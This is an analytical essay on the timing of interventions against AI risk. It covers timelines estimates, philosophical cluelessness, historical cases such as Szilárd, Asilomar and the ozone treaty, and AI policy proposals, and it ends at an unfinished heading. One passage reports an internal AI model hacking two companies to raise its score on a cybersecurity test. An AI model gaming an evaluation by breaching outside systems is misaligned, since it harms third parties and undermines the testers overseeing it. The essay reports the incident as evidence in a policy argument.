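Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, adds a factor that this argument omits. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well. They compared AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They thought a few people would be more likely to seize power during a fast transition if the date was 2027, and authoritarian governments would be more likely to lead if it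 was 2045. Taylor put the value of a future without takeover at 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, where 1 is a near-best outcome. MacAskill's figures were 0.044 and 0.068. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 case.

They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably meet that test. Donors probably don't, since it is hard to spend billions well in a year or two. For work on improving a future without takeover, they lean towards 2045, because humanity is more likely to have avoided takeover by then and the work is useful only if it has. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the value of the future highest for short timelines, so the distinction between kinds of work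 seems more reliable than the figures.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away. He defines it as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. Even Kokotajlo, whose median for AI matching top experts at nearly all mental tasks was 2030, had an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord concludes that nobody should plan around a single year.

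A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner than that, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. Long research projects may lose even less. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people can hand an unfinished research agenda to AIs once they can do research. That depends on AI becoming capable and trustworthy enough to finish the work before it becomes dangerous.

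Ord's 80% accounts only for the chance of being too late. A post in the newsletter Multiplier also considers how leverage changes over time. Suppose someone could take a policy job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree, which would make each later year of work 40% more valuable until 2036. The post takes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions about AI will happen and multiplies them by the leverage of work aimed at each period.

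| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

Without the leverage column, the degree wins by 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 to 60. With it, the degree loses by roughly 60 to 87. The threes in that column come from crudely reusing a 2024 survey on a slightly different question, and may be "totally wrong", according to the post. But the degree loses if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, which is far below the threefold advantage used here. The example also assumes that a new graduate in an entry-level job can affect those early decisions at all, which is doubtful.

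In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's argument but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, leans the same way, partly because someone who prepares for an early date and turns out to be wrong has time to change plans, whereas someone who prepares for a late date may not. Building a community is an exception, because nobody can rush it at the end. Delaney suggests planning for a date by which AI has about a 30% chance of arriving. He would have staff at AI companies concentrate on earlier dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

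### Dividing effort between dates

Much of this disagreement is about what one more person should do, and the answer depends on what everyone else is already doing. For a whole community, a simple calculation combines Ord's tenfold guess about growth with Cotton-Barratt's logarithm. Suppose the danger arrives early with probability $q$. The community puts a share $s$ of its effort into research that will be ready in time, and the rest into growth, which yields ten times as much work but only if the danger arrives late. It should choose $s$ to maximise

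$$q\,\ln s + (1-q)\,\ln\big(10\,(1-s)\big)$$

and the best choice is $s = q$. If early arrival has a 10% chance, a tenth of the effort should go to it. The tenfold multiplier makes no difference to the split, because inside a logarithm it only adds a constant.

Other people's work does change the best split. Suppose outsiders would do nothing in the early case but, in the late case, would contribute as much as the community could by putting everything into growth. The second logarithm becomes $\ln(10(1-s) + 10)$, and the best share for the early case doubles to 20%. The formula assumes that early research is useless if the danger comes late. It is also inaccurate when effort is so small that success is hopeless or so large that success is nearly certain. Within those limits, it gives a reason to work on both cases, even if the next hour of work would achieve much more in one of them.

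Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may already do too much, although he says it is hard to know their full portfolio of work. The *Multiplier* post leaves open whether the field's current split is far from the post's own figures. A count of who is preparing for which dates would probably settle more of this dispute than further forecasts would. At least one large funder, Coefficient Giving, divides its work by date. Its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the funder's other AI teams hedge across dates.

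### The 2014 advice in hindsight

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015. It concentrated on building institutions and training people, according to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, and this was close to what Ord had recommended. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, calls that view and the early investment in the field "very prescient in hindsight". MATS, one of the training programmes Coefficient Giving funds, now takes more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year.

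Funding grew as well. Cook and Corlouer counted a total of $157 million in AI-related grants from Open Philanthropy up to 2022. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

Turning money into research proved harder. Coefficient Giving has said that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and then had to catch up. Favaloro, who makes grants in that area, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held Coefficient Giving back, and that a search for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. This looks like serial depth, the consideration Ord had been least sure of, because people need years of practice before they can lead or judge a research project, and a larger budget doesn't shorten those years by much.

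Ord's argument about nearsightedness holds up better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist in 2014, so research tailored to the AI systems people imagined then could easily have been irrelevant to the ones that were built. It is not obvious that more of that research would have helped.

A better portfolio would probably have kept its emphasis on growth but also funded a modest research programme from the start, mainly to train people and improve its funders' judgment. By the calculation above, Karnofsky's 10% would have justified devoting between a tenth and a fifth of the effort to preparing for early arrival. The portfolio would also have needed a rule for moving money into direct work as forecasts shortened. Ord notes that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, which would have given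 a funder with such a rule a clear signal to act.

This verdict is provisional because it comes from one history and partly from funders assessing their own choices. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured Ord's essay again in 2026, one reader made the opposite complaint, that the movement had repeatedly pulled talent out of the work that made it grow. The verdict also depends on when transformative AI arrives, which is still unknown. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord kept his median at 2038 but could not rule out arrival within nine months. The years spent on growth would look too long if it arrived in 2028, while a 2045 arrival would make the present rush into direct work look premature.

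## Whether an early action can be known to help

Twelve years later, we still don't know whether Ord's 2014 advice was good, and people choosing what to do now have even less evidence. The case for early intervention assumes that we can tell which changes help. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can almost never tell whether an action's overall consequences will be good. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

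In Lenman's example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman's life around 100 BC. This looks like a good deed, but suppose the woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

1. Nearly every action has a vast number of effects that nobody can foresee.
2. Together, the unforeseeable effects are much larger than the foreseeable ones.
3. So nobody can tell whether an action makes the world better or worse overall.

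Lenman aimed this argument at consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the problem extends beyond consequentialism.

Greaves defends the first step with the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then get home slightly earlier or later than they otherwise would have, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

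It is tempting to think that so many effects must cancel out. Suppose the help does 1 unit of foreseeable good and has $n$ unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The average size of their sum $S_n$, ignoring its sign, is

$$E\,|S_n| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

which keeps growing as $n$ grows. With 10,000 such effects, the sum is about 80 on average, in one direction or the other. The chance that helping the old lady turns out for the best is 50.4%.

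### Unknown effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves accepts that nobody can know how helping the old lady will turn out, but thinks the decision is still easy. The 10,000 effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they add nothing to the expected value of helping, which is still 1. This is simple cluelessness, and a random nudge to a chaotic system is another example, because it is as likely to cause a harmful event as to prevent one.

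The reply relies on a principle of indifference, the principle that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Applied carelessly, it gives contradictory results. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The chance that its cover is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are all the different colours. Many philosophers, including Lenman, reject the principle for this reason.

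Greaves thinks a restricted version must be right, because without something like it doctors could not work out what a medical test result implies about a patient. It also seems to fit the case of the old lady, since for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this, arguing that Greaves has no sound way to separate the simple cases from the difficult ones.

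### Systematic reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the difficult cases "complex cluelessness". In these cases, we have some reasons to think that one action's less foreseeable effects will tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. The arguments on the two sides are about different things, such as crowding and economic growth, so they don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do. The lack of agreement alone doesn't justify treating the two sides as equally likely to be right.

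Early intervention against a technological risk usually involves complex cluelessness. Restricting a technology may buy time for safety research and make later rules easier to pass. It may also let a less careful rival take the lead, drive the work into secrecy, or make people ignore the next warning if the danger is slow to appear. Warnings can also backfire. Some people who warned about advanced AI years ago now worry that they helped inspire the companies building it.

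An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affects a decision. Suppose a restriction does 5 units of harm and the catastrophe would do 1,000. One sensible analyst thinks the restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, so its net value is 30 − 5 = 25. Another expects rivals to take over the work and thinks the chance will rise by one point, for a net value of −10 − 5 = −15. If the evidence doesn't favour either view, one might keep the whole range from −15 to 25 rather than pick one number. Adding a benefit of 1 to the restriction shifts the range to between −14 and 26, which still doesn't settle whether the restriction is better than doing nothing. If the two options had been exactly equal in value, that extra 1 would have made the restriction better.

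Greaves considers several rules for making decisions when one's probabilities are a range. A liberal rule permits both options in this example, and a strict one permits neither. Greaves prefers a rule under which there is no definite answer about whether the restriction is permissible, because this best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

But she also doubts how much the discomfort should count. Going to war, raising taxes to pay for schools and choosing a career all have good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make such decisions without despairing. This is a fair point about early intervention too, but a government can usually see what a tax does within a few years and change it, while it may never see the effect of an action meant to prevent a rare catastrophe.

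### Replies to complex cluelessness

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that some actions have predictable long-run effects because they change the chance that the world ends up in a lasting state, such as human extinction. They compare the world to a ball on a putting green on a windy day. Nobody can predict where the ball will be in ten minutes, unless it falls into the hole, where it will stay.

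By one estimate, a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. If the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, that saves 50 million lives on average, at $400 each.

This explains how an effect can last, but it doesn't guarantee that the effect will be good. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. A one-in-two-million chance of such an attack this century would cancel the whole benefit of being able to deflect asteroids. Planning for a technology transition has the further difficulty that rival companies, unlike asteroids, can react to the plan.

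Other replies do not rely on estimating the total. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, distinguish making the right choice from choosing reasonably, and suggest that clueless people can choose reasonably by using rules of thumb. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop the common-sense idea of ignoring the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In one version, the decision maker sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. The main difficulty is that the method can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues think the method favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future, so it would support an early intervention mainly to help people alive in the next few decades.

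The most developed recent version of the argument is DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026). DiGiovanni argues that we can prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone it affects only if we expect that a much better-informed version of ourselves would judge its total consequences to be better. DiGiovanni holds that our picture of those consequences is too coarse for us to say what that better-informed self would think, so concern for everyone's good gives no reason to prefer any action to any other, though other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. In reply to Thorstad and Mogensen, DiGiovanni argues that a rule of thumb is no guide to total consequences unless there is some reason to think it tracks them.

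In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies to this argument. According to Aldred's *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (2026), the judges received 76 essays and awarded several prizes, but withheld one of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had worked with him on bracketing.

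Two of the winning ideas help here. The first is that someone who can give only a range of probabilities can still rule out any option that is not the best at any probability in that range. In the earlier example of a technology that might be dangerous, preparing and then waiting was the best plan if the probability of danger was between about 2.5% and 12%. Someone whose range fell within those limits could reject the other two plans without settling on a single probability. The idea helps less when several options are each best somewhere in the range, and one judge called being best under some probability "a very thin form of support".

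The other idea, from Magnus Vinding, is that preferences can come in degrees. One possible measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The restriction above has a midpoint of 5 and a half-width of 20, and doing nothing is worth exactly 0, so the restriction scores 5/20 = 0.25. A score of 1 would mean the restriction was at least as good as doing nothing throughout its range. One of the judges found the idea interesting but thinks the edges of such ranges are too vague for it to work in practice. The same vagueness makes it hard to show that the ranges always include both good and bad values, which the cluelessness argument depends on.

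For a rare, high-impact risk, it is often enough to ask whether an early action lowers that risk over the next few decades and what drawbacks it has in the meantime. Similarly, a doctor can know that a measles vaccine prevents measles without knowing how vaccination will affect the year 3000. This narrower question avoids most of the difficulties that make total consequences unknowable, but not those caused by rivals, secrecy and ignored warnings. History offers some evidence of how well people have answered such questions.

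### Leó Szilárd and the atomic bomb

People often cite the physicist Leó Szilárd as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. Katja Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, checked the story in a 2015 report.

According to MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Grace's findings, Leo Szilard correctly predicted that nuclear chain reactions were possible, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and that such weapons could matter greatly in the conflict with Germany.

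Szilárd's first action achieved little. In 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon, he filed a patent on the chain reaction and asked the British authorities to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd hoped to get the military interested enough to pay for research. The authorities kept the patent secret but didn't fund him. Wellerstein thinks that was reasonable, because the idea required a nuclear reaction that nobody had observed. Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of the nucleus, only at the end of 1938, and Szilárd had been imagining a different reaction. MIRI finds it unclear whether he meant to hide the idea or to alert the military, and concludes that the patent did neither. But the patent kept him thinking about the problem, so when he heard about fission he saw at once what it might mean.

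Szilárd then asked physicists not to publish results that would help anyone build a bomb. The most important result was the number of neutrons each fission released, since a chain reaction needs more than one on average. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published a figure of 3.5 (the modern value is about 2.5). Several countries began nuclear weapons programmes as a result. As is often the case with discoveries, several groups were able to do the experiment, so withholding the result would probably not have kept it secret for long.

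The campaign still had some effect. Szilárd persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite was suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project came to depend on heavy water, which was very scarce. Publishing the American measurements might have corrected this mistake, although some historians think the Germans knew about the impurities and were put off by the cost of removing them. The campaign also gave physicists a system for screening publications, which grew into the wartime secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set up the system expected it to be temporary, but much of the secrecy outlasted the war.

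In August 1939 Szilárd got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about German work on a bomb. The letter led directly to a small committee that paid for experiments, although Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the popular version, in which it eventually led to the Manhattan Project. By 1941 the Americans thought a bomb would probably be too difficult to build during the war. British scientists had concluded that the United States could build one, but the committee's chairman did not pass on their report. A British visitor then convinced the science administrator Vannevar Bush, who took over the work and greatly expanded it. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come at a noticeably different time without the letter, because some other part of the government would have set up a similar committee.

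Grace concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Secrecy was still a good bet in 1939, because nobody knew then how the German project would go, and a delay could have been decisive if it had gone well.

It is harder to say whether the letter was a good idea. Szilárd wanted to protect the world from a German bomb, but by the end of the war he was petitioning against using the American one on Japan, partly because he feared an arms race. If the letter had really sped up the American bomb, as in the popular version, the case for sending it would depend on how one weighs the threat of a German bomb, which Germany never came close to building, against the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the nuclear rivalry that followed.

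### The Asilomar conference

Szilárd mostly acted alone or with a few colleagues, but the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA persuaded their whole field to pause its riskiest experiments. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to other DNA, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg dropped the plan. A year later a new method made it easy for almost any laboratory to combine DNA in this way. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows every scientist complied. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, in California, ended the halt and recommended safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made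 the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

The feared harms included gut bacteria that caused cancer and new germs that resisted drugs. These dangers turned out to be almost nonexistent, and Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that scientists still disagree about whether they should have known that at the time. The predictions could still have been reasonable, since many of those who called for caution claimed only that disaster was possible and worth guarding against, not that it was likely.

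Since there was no danger, the rules prevented no disaster. Grace therefore asks what they would have done if the danger had been real, and suggests that the answer depends on how often organisms escaped. If organisms escaped about once a month and the rules halved that rate, the rules would have halved the harm from organisms that caused brief stomach aches. But if a single escape could destroy civilisation, the rules would have delayed that disaster by about a month.

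The same rules would have helped much more if escapes had been rare. With one escape every 100 years on average, the chance of at least one in a decade is 9.5%, and halving the rate cuts that chance to 4.9%. With monthly escapes, halving the rate still leaves only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through a year without one. Nobody at Asilomar had good figures for the rate. The scientists also relied partly on strains of *E. coli* that were not supposed to survive outside the laboratory, but these later proved hardier than expected.

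It is also unclear whether the scientists would have kept the halt in place if the experiments had looked more dangerous. Many of them wanted to get back to work, disliked the prospect of government regulation, and thought that science should not have limits. They did put off a small class of especially dangerous experiments.

The side effects are easier to establish. Even leaving aside the main danger, the conference had systematic effects, both good and bad. The field had attracted newcomers whose handling of microbes shocked experienced microbiologists, and the rules forced them to learn proper safety procedures. Berg thinks the scientists won a good deal of public trust by raising the alarm themselves. MIRI concludes that the conference plausibly averted regulation, but leaves open whether that was good for society. Among the harms, the halt delayed promising research. David Baltimore,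 one of the organisers, also thinks that worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural germs, which he considers the more likely biological weapons.

The scientists at Asilomar acted before any harm had appeared, but Baltimore recalls that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because the experiments already under way gave them enough to do. Asilomar is therefore better evidence about how to respond to a new danger than about whether anyone can prepare for one decades in advance.

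### The ozone layer

The ozone layer is the strongest of the three cases, because the danger was real and scientists could check each link in the chain that led to it. Molina and Rowland had worked out in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, last long enough in the air to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

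$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \to ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \to Cl + O_2}$$

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World production fell for a few years and then rose again as other uses grew. The bans may have made the problem seem solved. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s.

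In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 7% of ozone would eventually be lost. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 2 to 4% in 1984. The latest science would therefore have supported a decision in 1984 to wait for firmer evidence.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. The instrument that revealed this ozone hole had been taking measurements since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging ozone. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. No forecast had included the hole, because the models left out the reactions on the surface of icy clouds that it depends on. But those reactions also need chlorine, which CFCs supply, so cutting CFCs was still the right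 thing to do even though the early forecasts had the size, place and timing of the damage wrong.

In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled the cause of the ozone hole, though flights over Antarctica that month found strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The original cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up, so governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. Rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996. The ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 state in the 2060s.

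To estimate how much harm regulation prevented, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues in 2009 simulated a world in which governments had never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production had grown by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, and sunburning radiation in northern summers more than doubled by 2060. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that without regulation the Antarctic ozone hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

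These models are much better evidence than anyone has for Szilárd or Asilomar, because scientists can test their chemistry against the real atmosphere. Their assumption about people is weaker. If the Montreal talks had failed, governments would very likely have tried again before two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared. It might be fairer to compare the actual treaty with one signed ten years later. At 3% growth, the extra decade would have added roughly eleven and a half times the annual output of 1987, and much of it would still be in the air because the main CFCs stay there for 50 to 100 years. The harm would have been serious, but far less than in Newman's simulation.

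The warning and the national bans came before any observed damage, but the treaty requiring large cuts came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The treaty was early relative to most of the harm, since skin cancers develop over decades, but not relative to the first clear evidence. The early research probably did more good than the early bans. Without the work of the 1970s, governments would have had to wait for an explanation of the hole after its discovery in 1985.

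### Selection bias and disasters that never happened

All three cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Grace notes that most of the measures taken around Asilomar achieved their immediate aims, but adds that this is to be expected, because people picked those measures out afterwards for being important. Individual stories are also simplified. Wellerstein says that popular accounts present Szilárd as an unambiguous visionary by leaving out his errors, and describes him as "half-crank and half-visionary". When Grace asked him for other cases of someone predicting a problem many years ahead and doing something useful about it, he could name predictions of nuclear-tipped rockets and the hydrogen bomb, but no useful preparation.

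A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that out of 100 early interventions, 10 helped, 10 did harm and 80 made no difference. Writers each devote a book to one case, covering 8 of the successes, 2 of the harmful cases and 4 that made no difference. A reader of all 14 books would conclude that early intervention works 57% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The bias can also run the other way. People remember ignored warnings like Van Veen's about the Dutch dikes because the flood came. To get an accurate rate, someone would have to list the warnings and actions of a period before looking at how they turned out.

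When disasters are rare, a successful intervention and an unnecessary one usually look the same afterwards. Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an intervention may have halved it. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is 99% if the intervention worked and 98% if it did nothing. That outcome is only about 1.01 times as likely if the intervention worked, so it is very weak evidence that it did. An 80% chance of detecting the difference by counting catastrophes would require about 2,300 such technologies with the intervention and 2,300 without it.

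Studying a single case closely doesn't fully solve this either. Ord (2022) warns that the development of a technology like the atomic bomb might not turn out the same way twice, and recommends treating its history as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map. The philosopher Alan Hájek goes further in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, where he calls the foundations of judging actions by their actual consequences "highly dubious" and considers using probabilities of consequences instead. That seems the right approach for historical cases. There may be no good answer to whether Germany would have built a bomb without Szilárd, but one can still ask whether he made a German bomb less likely.

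The best evidence usually comes from something that happens more often than the disaster and has a known connection to it. Grace gives the example of a person who fears that global warming will stop the ocean current that keeps Europe warm. If they are confident that carbon dioxide drives the risk, they can measure whether a policy reduces carbon dioxide, even if the current never stops. She found no strong equivalent at Asilomar.

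For the ozone layer, the equivalent is the amount of CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that the level of one of them, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than it should have been if countries were keeping to the treaty. Other researchers traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and within a few years emissions had dropped again. The measurements showed that the treaty was failing in one place, and later that the correction had worked, without anyone having to wait for skin cancer rates to rise.

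A measurement like this is only as good as its link to the harm. The weakened *E. coli* seemed to offer a similar measurement, since a strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory cannot start an epidemic. But the strain was tougher than it first appeared. If the organisms had been dangerous, the scientists would have had much less protection than the measure led them to believe.

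## Restricting AI early or preparing to act later

Governments could tighten the ozone treaty as new measurements came in because the chemistry stayed the same while they negotiated. AI changes faster than evidence about its dangers accumulates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

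California nearly restricted AI too early. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that if SB 1047 had become law, changing the $100 million threshold would have required another bill.

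Waiting for evidence of danger before restricting AI is risky because the evidence may come only when harm occurs. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The test was meant to reveal danger before any harm occurred, but the model caused harm during the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

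### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and quickly build the means to regulate well later. Their argument has four premises.

1. There is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle their risks and benefits.
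3. A technology this important to national security will need some government oversight eventually.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Nearly all the proposed measures build the capacity to respond, which is one of the three kinds of early intervention. Companies would report test results and security measures to a government office and publish the less sensitive information. Independent auditors would check these reports, and employees could warn the government about a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. Government experts would also test models themselves. The burden on companies can be small. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

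Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition would justify a measure's cost many times over. But multiplying a small chance by a large enough benefit can justify almost any expense. Their argument also assumes that a measure that doesn't help only wastes money. A government with detailed information about AI companies and broad powers over them could use both badly, and Winter and Bullock accept that giving agencies so much discretion raises democratic and constitutional concerns.

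The fourth premise creates a more serious problem, because institutions that take years to build won't be ready if dangerous AI is only a year or two away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all six forecasters from the AI Futures Project expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Forecasts that change this much in three months are a poor basis for a timetable, but they are enough to cast doubt on a plan that takes years to carry out.

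### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour preparation, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Before a new method has large effects, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. The last of these steps is especially slow in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

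If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to find and fix most problems as they appear. They therefore recommend that governments reduce uncertainty by funding research on risks and tracking how people use AI and how it fails. They also want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. They would place many defences outside the AI model. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

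They also warn that drastic measures could do harm. Keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies would concentrate power, create single points of failure, and deprive defenders of good tools. They concede that policymakers face a dilemma, because measures that protect against an uncontrollable superintelligence may increase the risks from ordinary AI, and vice versa.

Their argument is weakest when applied to AI companies. Slow adoption protects a hospital or a power grid, but a company that invents a better AI system can use it for research the same day. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Much more capable systems could therefore arrive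 before other institutions have adapted to the present ones, although faster progress at an AI company doesn't show that the rest of the economy will change as quickly.

### Setting limits before the evidence is complete

Advocates of early limits doubt that preparation alone can keep up with AI development. They think dangerous AI may arrive soon, that learning to build it safely will take much longer, and that developers can slow down if governments make them all do so together.

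The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

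A more moderate group wants to be able to slow AI development but doesn't insist on doing so yet. Employees at several leading companies signed a 2026 open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments need to prepare now to cooperate on a slowdown, because otherwise they will have to coordinate by much worse methods or won't manage it at all.

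Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the need to slow down but rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because AI's benefits are so great. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that a country that paused might later resume from a worse position.

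Lifland agrees that America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks necessary, so his plan depends heavily on an agreement. For a shorter slowdown, Parrack (2026) answers the objection about China in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimating that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China and arguing that this matters more than a few months' lead in research.

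Suppose the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and both countries use 64% of theirs to develop more capable systems. If the United States alone cut its share to 15%, American developers would have 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 units of computing power for this work and Chinese developers would have 0.64, so the United States would still have about twice as much. But if four American companies split their total equally and China pooled its 0.64 units in one project, each American company would have about half as much as the Chinese project. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls on chips failed. This rough calculation supports a slowdown of a year or two more strongly than one lasting until 2040.

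### Commitments triggered by evidence

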